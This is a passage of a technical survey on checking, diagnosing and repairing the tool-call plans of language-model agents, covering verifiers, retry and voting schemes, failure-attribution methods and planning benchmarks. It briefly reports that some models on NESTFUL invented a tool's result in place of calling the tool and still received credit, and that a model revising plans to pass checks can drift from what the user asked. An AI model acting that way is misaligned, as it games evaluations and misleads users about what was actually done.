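Fixed rules can't cover everything a particular question requires. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a checklist for each question, based on the question and the tool descriptions. The checklist covers whether the model's program uses the right tools, calls them correctly, takes its values from real results and returns the right kind of answer. The model then grades its program against the checklist and revises the program up to five times before running it.

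In one example, a user wants a hotel with a gym but no pool. The program passes "-pool" to the booking tool as a preference, which the tool doesn't support. The call would run without an error, but the model's checks flag it, and the revised program removes hotels with pools afterwards.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on M3ToolEval, whose tasks require several connected calls. The table shows average success.

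| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 62% |
| Model criticises its program freely | 64% |
| Model runs its program and revises it | 74% |
| Same list of checks for every question | 78% |
| New list of checks for each question | 86% |

Surprisingly, checking a program beforehand worked better than running it and then revising it. LeVine and colleagues explain that the second method revised programs only after a crash, and most faulty programs didn't crash. A version that also examined strange results might have done better.

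The gains were largest on travel tasks, where values pass between several calls, and small or absent on API-Bank, where most tasks need a single call. The method also depends on accurate tool descriptions. It still helped when the researchers shortened the descriptions, but it did worse than the alternatives when the descriptions contained wrong argument names.

A language model used as a checker can reject a correct result or accept a wrong one (*COVENANT*, 2026), so its approval doesn't prove that a plan is valid.

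### A checker trained on faulty plans

*GNNVerifier* uses a graph neural network, a type of model that passes information along the arrows of a graph. It treats the plan as a dependency graph in which each step has a tool and a short description. The network gives three kinds of score between 0 and 1:

- how plausible the whole plan is for the request
- how likely each step is to use the wrong tool
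- how likely each arrow is to be unreliable, for example because a step is missing there

Training the network requires faulty plans with the errors marked. These are scarce, so the researchers made their own from correct plans by replacing a tool with a similar one, deleting steps from a chain, or merging several steps into one. They kept only changes that left the types compatible, so the network had to learn to recognize errors that a type check would miss. They gave plans with more serious changes lower target scores.

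If a new plan scores too low, a language model may replace tools at the risky steps or insert steps at the risky arrows, choosing from a list of candidates. The software keeps the new version only if it scores higher. In the warehouse plan, an arrow runs directly from an order count to the final subtraction, `subtract($5,$3)`, much as it would in a chain whose division step had been deleted. A network trained on similar plans might therefore flag that arrow.

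The table shows results for GPT-4o when it wrote each plan in one go. Accuracy is the share of plans whose tools and arrows exactly matched a reference plan.

| Tasks | No check | Model revises alone | Type rules | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models (HuggingFace) | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Everyday services | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
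| UltraTool | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

GPT-4o made its plans worse on all four datasets when it revised them without a diagnosis. Checking plans with simple type rules did not make them worse, and on UltraTool it worked almost as well as GNNVerifier, the trained network. GNNVerifier improved on unchecked plans by 0.2 to 31 percentage points across the four datasets and three ways of writing plans.

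The method depends on the arrows. With an ordinary network that didn't pass information along the arrows, accuracy on the HuggingFace tasks was 33.0%, slightly lower than with no check.

These gains may overstate how much better the plans became. Exact match counts a valid plan as wrong if it differs from the reference. The network was trained on thousands of reference plans of the same kind and learned from them how often one tool followed another, so some of its corrections may only have moved plans closer to the reference writers' habits. Anyone with a new set of tools would also need a collection of correct plans to train on.

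### Measuring how far a run stays valid

The results so far concern plans or final answers, but Rezaeian and colleagues also measured whether checking a plan makes its individual calls more reliable. They looked at the prefixes of each run, meaning its first call, its first two calls and so on. A prefix is executable if, when each call's turn comes, the tool is available, the arguments fit the schema, any earlier values it needs exist and are up to date, the preconditions hold, and the test environment accepts the call.

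Two of their measures follow from this definition:

first-error depth = position of the first call that fails, or the number of calls + 1 if none fails

share valid throughout = runs in which no call fails ÷ all runs

A warehouse run that ends with `subtract($8,$3)` has a first-error depth of 7. One that ends with `subtract($5,$3)` has a depth of 8, the same as a correct run, because the calculator accepts the call. Fixing an error later doesn't change the depth. The agent that first tried to delete a contact by phone number has a depth of 1, even though it later deleted the right contact.

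Rezaeian and colleagues compared four agent designs:

- **No plan:** The model works step by step, as in ReAct.
- **Loose plan:** The model writes a plan first but doesn't have to follow it.
- **Unchecked plan:** The model receives the plan as an explicit guide for its calls.
- **Checked plan:** A language model first checks the plan's tools, arguments, references and preconditions. If it finds a fault, the planner tries again, with at most five plans in total.

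A separate program that used no language model checked whether the calls in each run were valid. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, 200 from ToolSandbox, and 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench. Each cell gives the share of runs in which every call was valid, then the share that succeeded.

| Design | BFCL | ToolSandbox | τ³-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 69%, 61% | 74%, 59% | 95%, 43% |
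| Loose plan | 78%, 78% | 82%, 61% | 94%, 46% |
| Unchecked plan | 47%, 94% | 48%, 69% | 93%, 51% |
| Checked plan | 94%, 94% | 94%, 63% | 93%, 46% |

On BFCL, the designs with unchecked and checked plans both succeeded in 94% of runs, so measuring only outcomes would not distinguish them. But with an unchecked plan, more than half of the runs included a failed call, and in 23% of runs the first call failed. The model recovered in 88% of the runs with a failed call. Llama 4 Maverick relied on recovery even more. With an unchecked plan, 138 of its 148 successful BFCL runs included a failed call.

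Whether preventing invalid calls matters depends on the tools. A rejected call may waste only a little time, but some calls cost money or change data before they fail. On ToolSandbox, checking almost doubled the share of GPT-5.4's runs that were valid throughout, but the final success rate was 63% with checking and 69% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

On BFCL, GPT-5.4 recovered from most failed calls when it had an unchecked plan, but never when it had no plan, a loose plan or a checked plan. Only 12 runs with a checked plan had a failed call, compared with 61 runs with no plan. The unchecked plan may have helped the model return to the task after an error, but the results don't establish this.

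### Why checking didn't help on airline and retail tasks

On τ³-bench, checking the plan brought no clear benefit. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve, since all its calls were valid in 93% to 95% of runs, depending on the design. That can't fully explain the result, because Llama 4 Maverick had plenty of room to improve, yet all its calls were valid in 60% of runs with an unchecked plan and 51% with a checked one.

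Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that BFCL's tasks mostly let a model work out its calls in advance, while in τ³-bench the customer's replies and changes to the stored data can make a plan out of date. They offer this as a possible explanation and haven't tested it. It fits the general weakness of advance plans, since a check made at the start can't cover what the customer says later.

In a further experiment on these tasks, GPT-5.4 started from the same plans with and without a check. Allowing up to five plans raised the share of valid runs by only 0.6 percentage points (plausible range −1.8 to 3.0) and added about three minutes and 41,000 tokens per task. When the weaker GPT-4.1 did the checking, final success fell by 8.5 points, so using a poor checker may be worse than not checking.

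The study also can't fully separate the effect of checking from that of extra computation, since the agents with checked plans had more chances to reason about the task. Rezaeian and colleagues didn't test the simpler alternative of using software to force every call to fit its schema, which could have prevented some of the same failures with much less computation.

### What a valid plan guarantees

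If a plan passes all six checks, every call should run, as long as the tool descriptions are complete and correct and nothing relevant changes between the checks and the call.

A check also covers only what is visible in the plan. PlanCompiler confirms that a filter has a condition but not that the condition makes sense. It has a tool that accepts any database query, and the model sometimes grouped and counted data with that tool instead of the restricted one meant for this. The checker couldn't inspect the contents of the query, and some of the results lacked the required count.

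Correcting a plan until it passes can move it further from the request. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a user wants two trucks to drive to their targets at the same time. The model first plans this correctly, but the software reports that the trucks would collide. The model may then send one truck after the other, which is safe and passes every check but isn't what the user asked for. *CamAgent* (2026), a system for analysing wildlife photographs, lets its checker reject calls but not rewrite the plan, so the checker can't change the task, although the model still can when it writes a new plan.

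The warehouse plan that subtracts one total cost from the other would also pass all six checks, even though it doesn't give the difference in cost per order. Both references point to earlier steps, both numbers are amounts of money, and subtracting them is a valid operation.

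## Finding and repairing a wrong step during or after a run

Once a plan is running, the model and the software around it can look at actual results. A step that has gone wrong may produce an error message, a value that makes no sense, or different results when the model repeats it. The table shows which errors each sign can reveal in the warehouse plan, where the correct count of South's orders is 10,000.

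| Sign | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | A count of 0, because `$6` can't divide by it | A count of 1,000 |
| Implausible value | A count of 1,000, which makes South's cost 90.00 per order against North's 7.00 | A count of 10,500 |
| Disagreement between attempts | The model copies 90,000 as 9,000 in one attempt out of three | A database that returns 10,500 every time |

Repeating a call exposes only errors that vary between attempts. Catching an error that recurs every time requires getting the value another way, such as by adding up South's daily orders. Babu and Indukuri's checkers did something similar when they used the original request to identify which record it referred to.

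### Do models notice wrong results?

In Kraishan's experiment, models noticed explicit errors far more often than silently altered values. They detected timeouts, missing tools and renamed arguments at rates within one percentage point of each other, although each error calls for a different response. The models seem to react mainly to the error message itself. To notice an altered value, a model must compare it with other information, for example a car's reported fuel level with the size of its tank.

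Telling a model to look for problems didn't help. Kraishan added a line to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt asking it to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. The model noticed 59.6% of altered values with the line and 60.6% without it. Sun and colleagues had found in 2024 that changes to the prompt could teach models to doubt a broken calculator. Kraishan suggests their task was easier because the models judged a single output on request, whereas an agent has to notice the problem while carrying out a longer task.

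Reasoning before acting didn't clearly help either. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults less often (by 9.3 percentage points), changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), and recovered about as often. The pattern is clear only for the Qwen pair, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. Also, a language model judged whether each agent had noticed a fault by reading what the agent wrote, so faults that an agent noticed but didn't mention counted as missed.

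A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for recovery rates.

| Fault | Same final state | Extra steps | Same tool three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | – | – |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.53 | 21.4% |
| Renamed argument | 59.2% | 1.85 | 17.6% |
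| Altered value | 60.4% | 0.56 | 22.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.47 | 12.5% |

Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Altered values may do more harm than the result for them suggests, because recovery was judged by the state of the environment, and a wrong value that an agent only reads can make its answer wrong without changing that state. The warehouse plan changes nothing in the database, so a run that gave the manager the wrong amount would still count as recovered.

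### How quickly models fix failed calls

*PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied calls that return an error message. The models answered competition maths problems by writing and running Python programs. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-8B averaged 2.0 failed calls when its final answer was right and 14.6 when it was wrong. The medians were 1 and 4, so a few very long runs account for much of the difference.

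When the model fixed a failed call, it usually did so within a few turns. If it hadn't succeeded by then, it tended to stay stuck. In one run, it kept trying until it reached the turn limit and never gave an answer. In another, it stopped checking its work as the failures accumulated and drew a hasty, wrong conclusion.

Harder problems probably cause both more failed calls and more wrong answers, so these counts don't show that the failures do any harm. Better evidence comes from removing them. PruneTIR, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, does this with three rules:

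- When a call finally succeeds, the software deletes the failed attempts before it from the model's history.
- If two further turns don't fix a failed call, the software deletes the call and the attempts to fix it, and the model tries again from the point before it.
- After two such restarts in a row, the software tells the model to reason without the tool for a while.

The table shows accuracy first without these rules and then with them, averaged over 32 runs. BeyondAIME is a harder set of problems, and ReTool-32B is a model trained to use a Python interpreter.

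| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1%, 72.7% | 51.9%, 60.9% | 31.0%, 35.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.7%, 76.0% | 60.4%, 66.4% | 38.1%, 41.0% |
| ReTool-32B | 67.0%, 69.7% | 49.3%, 56.7% | 31.4%, 32.6% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, and on AIME 2024 Qwen3-8B also made 45.5% fewer calls. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a history full of errors can lead to more errors. But the comparison tests all three rules together, so some of the gain may come from the fresh attempts rather than the cleaner history. Stronger models that make fewer failed calls would presumably gain less.

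The rules also miss silent errors, because they treat any call that runs as a success. They could even point to the wrong step. If the database wrongly returns 0 for South's orders, the division at `$6` fails. Restarting from just before the division leaves the 0 in the history, so the division will fail again unless the model repeats the count.

### Retrying until a check accepts the result

A system can also check every result, including those of calls that ran normally, and retry when the check rejects one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) works out how reliable this can be. At each step, the system keeps the first of the model's results that the check accepts, then moves on. If the check rejects every attempt allowed at a step, the whole task stops.

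The chance that the system finishes with every kept result correct is at least

[(1 − *ρ*^*R*)(1 − *α*)]^*N*

- *N* is the number of steps.
- *R* is the number of attempts allowed at each step.
- *ρ* (rho) is the chance that the check rejects an attempt.
- *α* (alpha) is the share of accepted results that are wrong.

If *ρ* and *α* differ between steps, the formula uses the highest value of each among situations in which all the results kept so far are correct. All *R* attempts fail the check with probability *ρ*^*R*, so the check accepts at least one with probability 1 − *ρ*^*R*. The accepted result is correct with probability 1 − *α*. The product of these two probabilities is the chance of completing one step correctly, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance of completing the whole task correctly.

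Suppose a model gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, and the check accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, the check accepts 855 right results and 10 wrong ones, and rejects the other 135. So the rejection rate *ρ* is 13.5%, and the share of accepted results that are wrong, *α*, is 10 out of 865, or about 1.2%.

| Attempts allowed per step | Chance that all 20 results are right |
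|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 79% |
| No limit | 79% |

Retries help a great deal at first because they make the system less likely to run out of attempts. But they don't catch wrong results that the check accepts. The same check applies to every attempt, so a result accepted on the fifth attempt is just as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first.

For the formula to guarantee a given reliability, *α* must therefore be low enough by itself:

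*α* < 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*N*)

Here *δ* (delta) is the acceptable chance of failure. For 20 steps and 95% reliability, *α* must stay below about 0.26%. The limit is 0.73% for the seven steps of the warehouse plan and 0.05% for 100 steps. In the example above, the check would have to catch about 98% of wrong results instead of 90%, while still accepting as many right ones.

Allowing many retries per step need not lead to many attempts overall. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a task has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each, the check rejects half of all attempts, and *α* is at most 0.02%. The task succeeds more than 95% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limit allows 1,200. Making the check accurate is harder, because a stricter check may require more resources or reject more correct results.

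The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Attempts at the same step are independent and have the same chance of success.
- A rejected attempt doesn't influence the next one.
- The limits *ρ* and *α* hold at every step the system reaches with correct results.
- If every kept result is correct, the final answer is correct too.

Plans made of tool calls can easily break the assumption of independence. A database that returns 10,500 once will probably return it every time, so the check either accepts the wrong count immediately or rejects it until the attempts run out. A model that reads an error message before trying again also breaks the assumptions, although its retry may well succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula is a worst case in another respect, because it does not account for later steps repairing errors.

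The paper's experiments don't directly test this guarantee, because they use pairs of unrelated maths problems and arithmetic questions that a model answers in one go, not long chains of checked steps. They do show that retrying helps much more on some tasks than on others. A small DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved no base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so using retries in practice would require a check that could recognise the right answer.

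### Voting on every step

Voting is a way to check a result without knowing the right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that uses voting to check every step of a long task. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

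For each move, MAKER makes a fresh call to a language model. The prompt contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position it leads to. MAKER discards a reply if it's too long or in the wrong format, because both suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It repeats the call until one reply has come up *k* more times than any other, then uses the new position in the prompt for the next move.

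If the right reply has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, its chance of winning the vote is

*p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in 100 steps. If a reply must lead by two votes to win, a wrong reply wins about once in 9,800 steps, and with a lead of three, about once in 970,000. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

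MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before answering, with a lead of three. It completed all the moves without error. Reasoning models would have cost more without a clear benefit, since the smaller models had comparable error rates on single moves.

Voting works only if errors are mostly independent. If the model gives the right reply to a step 40% of the time and the same wrong reply the other 60%, sampling until one reply leads by three votes picks the right one only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would lower that percentage further.

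Some moves in the puzzle were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If errors had been spread evenly across the million steps, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of them. They were both wrong on far more steps when the system accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply reduced these shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

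The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, each position has one correct next move, and replies count as agreeing only if they match exactly. An open-ended step, such as deciding what to investigate after South's costs rise, can have several good answers in different words, so there may be no clear majority. The researchers leave such steps to future work, apart from a preliminary test in which a version of MAKER split up large multiplications by itself.

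In a plan made of tool calls, voting could help the model choose a tool or copy a value correctly. It can't correct a wrong order count, because every vote would be based on the same 10,500. If the tool sends a message or changes a record, the vote has to come before the call.

### Naming the step that caused a failure

Most recent work on failed runs follows *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* in looking for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would make the run succeed once the later steps run again.

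Which mistake is decisive can depend on how much the rerun fixes. Suppose the model miscopies a number at `$3` and makes an unrelated copying mistake at `$6`. If redoing the steps after `$3` also corrects `$6`, `$3` is decisive. If the rerun only carries the corrected value forward, neither mistake is decisive by itself. *FALAT* avoids this problem by defining a decisive set, the smallest group of steps that must be corrected together, although its experiments still look for a single step.

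The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling them, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive error: reading the whole record at once, judging one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the record contained the error.

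In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Some methods did worse than guessing. On runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with much longer records, the best accuracy for identifying the step was under 9%.

*TRAIL* (2025) instead tested whether a model acting as a judge could find every error in a run. Its 148 records contain 841 labelled errors, almost six per record. Some records come from a multi-agent research system answering questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The others, which are much longer, come from a single agent fixing software bugs in SWE-bench. The main score is joint accuracy, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines as the share of a judge's reported errors that match a labelled error in both location and type. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored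 18% on the GAIA records and 5% on the SWE-bench records. Three of the eight models tested couldn't take the longest records as input.

### Following dependencies back to the error

A step can look wrong just because it received a wrong value from an earlier step. Several methods from 2026 therefore trace which steps used which earlier results before identifying the step that caused the error.

FALAT first has a language model describe how the task should be done, without showing it the steps the agents took, so that the agents' mistaken reasoning doesn't influence the description. FALAT then summarises the run at several levels of detail, picks out suspicious steps and labels the links between them. The labels show, for example, that a step builds on an earlier one or that it introduces a new error. FALAT rules out steps that only build on a wrong result. For up to three remaining candidates,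 the model judges whether correcting the step would have led to the right answer. Finally, it compares the chosen step with its neighbours.

FALAT identified the exact wrong step in up to 46.0% of the 126 runs from automatically generated systems, where runs have at most ten steps, and in up to 29.1% of the 58 Magentic-One runs. With GPT-5.4 mini, accuracy on the automatically generated runs fell from 42.0% to 37.3% without the labels on the links and to 31.7% without the summaries.

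*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses dependencies more extensively. It links each tool request to its result, and each value to the later steps that use it. It splits a long record into segments and analyses each one in full alongside summaries of the others. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects.

In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. Step 12 retrieved one of the rankings correctly. At step 16, an agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth on the list, and included the film below it. Step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA followed the chain from step 12 to 16 to 19 and identified step 16 as the wrong step, as the human experts had.

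Deng and colleagues also reran the methods from 2025 on newer models. The table shows the range across GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on all 184 runs.

| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
| One step at a time | 22.3–27.2% | 59.2–60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 31.5–37.5% | 60.9–64.7% |
| DeFA | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |

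Newer models alone evidently didn't solve the problem, since they still found the exact step in fewer than one run in five when they read the whole record at once. DeFA found it roughly three times as often. But its advantage almost disappears when an answer within three steps is good enough, so a person who only wants to know where to start reading may do about as well with a single prompt. Three steps is also a lenient margin here, because most of the runs have ten steps or fewer.

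Long runs remain difficult. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Many of DeFA's errors occur when it chooses among its final candidates. The right step was among them in 83.2% of all runs, but DeFA picked it in only 52.7%. When the researchers removed the dependencies between the same candidates, accuracy fell to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the dependencies help.

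Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers inserted the errors on purpose. DeFA reached 80.3% with GLM-5.2, and even reading the whole record at once reached 69.7%. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so scores on the older benchmark probably better reflect how well these methods find real failures.

FALAT and DeFA use a language model to predict whether correcting the suspect step would have worked. They do not rerun the task with the correction, so they apply the definition of a decisive error only indirectly. They also have to infer the links between steps from the text of the record. A plan with references such as `$5` already contains these links, which should make diagnosis easier, although neither study tested this.

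### Runs with several errors

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) looks for all the errors in a run, as TRAIL requires. Its dependency graph connects kinds of error instead of steps. It builds the graph from labelled runs by finding which kinds tend to come before others and make them more likely. It then tests some of the connections by having a model repair the earlier error and continue the run, with all tool outputs kept the same. In one case, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context.

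A judge model uses this graph to make an initial list of errors. It then looks again for kinds of error that often follow those listed. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without and with EDGE. The F1 score for kinds of error penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

| Measure | GAIA records | SWE-bench records |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error (F1) | 33.5%, 42.1% | 26.7%, 39.0% |
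| Location | 35.7%, 30.2% | 6.4%, 16.6% |
| Joint accuracy | 13.7%, 15.3% | 1.4%, 2.0% |

EDGE made the judge better at recognising the kinds of error in a run, but not reliably better at locating the errors. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the graph, which records only how kinds of error occur together. They built the graph from the same runs they used for testing, which could have inflated the gains. When they kept 25 TRAIL records separate, EDGE still raised F1 by 8.4 percentage points for one model and 2.4 for another. These scores can't be compared with those of FALAT and DeFA, which name one decisive step per run.

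### From diagnosis to repair

Once the wrong step is known, the dependency graph shows which steps to repeat. If the fault is at `$5`, the executor can keep the results of `$1` to `$4`, get a new order count, and rerun only `$6` and `$7`. If the database keeps returning the same wrong number, the executor may have to get the count from another source.

An inexact diagnosis can still help in choosing where to restart a run. DeFA was within three steps of the decisive error in about 70% of the Who&When runs, so restarting three steps before the one it named would have rerun the faulty step at least that often. Restarting earlier takes a few extra calls and gives the model a chance to avoid the mistake, but it may repeat it. Restarting also can't undo effects outside the run, such as an email that gave the manager the wrong figure.

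A diagnosis can also improve later runs. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to Trace2Skill, a system that studies an agent's past runs and rewrites its instructions. They used 100 spreadsheet tasks to improve the instructions and another 100 to test them. Across two models and two sets of starting instructions, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis of failures. The largest gain was from 63% to 78%.

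## What benchmarks show about error rates

How often plans fail depends heavily on what a benchmark counts as a failure. Four kinds of score are common:

- Exact match counts a plan as right only if it equals a reference plan.
- Partial credit gives points for the parts of a plan that agree with the reference.
- Outcome success counts a run as right if its final answer or final state is right, whatever the route.
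- Success on every run, often written pass^k, counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all of *k* attempts.

The table shows how the first three would treat four attempts at the warehouse question. The reference is the seven-step plan that ends in `subtract($6,$3)`. Partial credit here is the number of steps that equal the reference step in the same position.

| Attempt | Exact match | Partial credit | Outcome |
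|---|---|---|---|
| Does South's steps before North's | Wrong | 2 of 7 | Right |
| Uses `divide($4,$2)` as `$6` | Wrong | 6 of 7 | Wrong |
| Has the right plan, but the database returns 10,500 for `$5` | Right | 7 of 7 | Wrong |
| Calls no tools and happens to guess 2.00 | Wrong | 0 of 7 | Right |

The first plan is correct but gets only two points because nearly every step has a different position or different references. Partial credit that ignored order would give it six points, the same as the incorrect second plan.

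Exact match also rejects plans with harmless extra calls. Maekawa and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 11.5 calls when it succeeded on FuncBenchGen tasks that needed 10.

Outcome success counts lucky guesses as correct, and it is only as strict as the answer it checks. If the manager had asked only which warehouse was cheaper, all four attempts could have counted as right. Outcome success also doesn't show failed calls that the model recovered from, so Rezaeian and colleagues measured prefix executability as well.

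The share of tasks a model solves on every run measures its consistency. A model that solves every task half the time has a success rate of 50%, but it solves only about 6% of tasks four times in a row. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never the rest gets 50% on both measures. A low consistency score can have causes outside the model, since a simulated customer may behave differently in each run. A high score may mean only that the model's output has little randomness.

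### NESTFUL: the right plan or the right answer

The tools in NESTFUL can be run, so the benchmark gives each plan both an exact-match score and an outcome score. Basu and colleagues built it from 1,415 maths problems, averaging 5.1 calls each, and 446 tasks with general Python functions, averaging 2.1. The table covers five of the models they tested. Each cell gives the share of plans that fully matched the reference, then the share that produced the right final answer.

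| Model | One worked example in the prompt | Three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28%, 59% | 28%, 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9%, 43% | 29%, 60% |
| Hammer 2.0 7B | 7%, 16% | 22%, 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3%, 10% | 7%, 14% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 12%, 3% | 17%, 6% |

On NESTFUL, GPT-4o reached the right answer about twice as often as it exactly matched the reference plan. Basu and colleagues explain that models may reach the same answer through different calls. Giving DeepSeek-V3 two more worked examples tripled its exact-match score but raised its rate of correct final answers by much less, so exact match probably also measured how well the model had learned NESTFUL's unfamiliar notation.

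In the xLAM results, fewer plans give the right answer than match the reference. This is odd, because a plan that matches a working reference should give the right answer. A possible explanation is that the match covers tool names and arguments but not the label that later calls need to refer to an earlier one. A plan without labels could then match the reference but fail to run.

The outcome score also has a weakness. When models worked step by step, some figured out a tool's result themselves instead of calling the tool and still got credit for the answer.

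The best models got about 75% of final answers right when a plan had one dependency, and far fewer when it had two or more. They also did worse when a step combined two earlier results, as `divide($1,$2)` does.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

### NesTools: good parts, broken plans

A model can do well on every part of a plan and still rarely get a whole plan right. *NesTools* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on 1,000 tasks, 830 of which had calls that used the results of earlier calls. GPT-3.5 wrote the tools and the reference plans, and people checked them. The tools can't run, so every score comes from comparing a model's plan with the reference plan.

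Han and colleagues' partial-credit scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missing items and items that shouldn't be there. The last column is the share of plans that were entirely correct.

| Model | Tools | Order | Arguments | References | Average | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 73.6 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.2 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 66.8 | 71.8 | 26.8% |
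| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 14.7% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the best average score but completed little more than half as many plans as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama models often gave an argument the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, even when the value was right. One such mistake lowers a partial-credit score only slightly but makes the whole plan fail.

Removing words such as "then" and "after that" from the requests lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score for order from 47.3 to 41.0. People don't always describe the steps of a task in the order they have to happen, so real requests may be harder than these.

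The same version of GPT-4o got 25.9% of whole plans right on NesTools and 28% on NESTFUL. This similarity means little because NESTFUL's plans are longer, averaging 4.4 calls to NesTools' 3.0, while NesTools adds five similar tools for every tool the task needs.

### DisasterBench

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models on 233 tasks with 26 tools for responding to disasters. A plan might forecast rainfall, convert the data, predict flood depth and then estimate traffic speeds. Many of the tools are easy to confuse, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light.

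The plans have 2.5 steps on average, and only three have more than four steps. Of the plans, 35 have a single step, 166 are chains and 32 have branches. A step can use the result of only one earlier step, so the format can't express `divide($1,$2)`, which uses two.

A plan counts as right only if every step has the same number, tool, inputs, outputs and dependencies as the reference. Chen and colleagues compared five planning methods:

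- In direct planning, the model writes the plan immediately.
- With chain of thought, it reasons in writing first.
- With tree of thought, it writes several candidate plans and votes for the best.
- With Reasoning via Planning (RAP), it searches a tree of partial plans, guided by its own ratings of them.
- With ReAct, it alternates between reasoning, choosing a tool and describing what the tool should return.

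No tool runs in any of these, so even the ReAct version is an advance plan in which the model imagines the results.

| Model | Direct planning | Best result | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.2% | 73.4% | Tree of thought |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 57.5% | 66.5% | Chain of thought |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.5% | 66.5% | Direct planning |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1% | 65.7% | RAP |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.9% | 65.7% | ReAct |
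| Qwen3-Max | 55.8% | 64.0% | Tree of thought |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1% | 62.7% | Chain of thought |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 62.2% | Chain of thought |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9% | 61.8% | ReAct |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.6% | 58.8% | Chain of thought |
| Ministral 14B | 20.2% | 50.6% | ReAct |
| Ministral 8B | 25.3% | 44.2% | ReAct |
| Ministral 3B | 10.3% | 36.9% | ReAct |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 28.3% | RAP |

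Chen and colleagues conclude that model capacity is the main limit. That conclusion fits the results at the bottom of the table but not the rest, where Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, solved as many tasks as GPT-5.4 (153).

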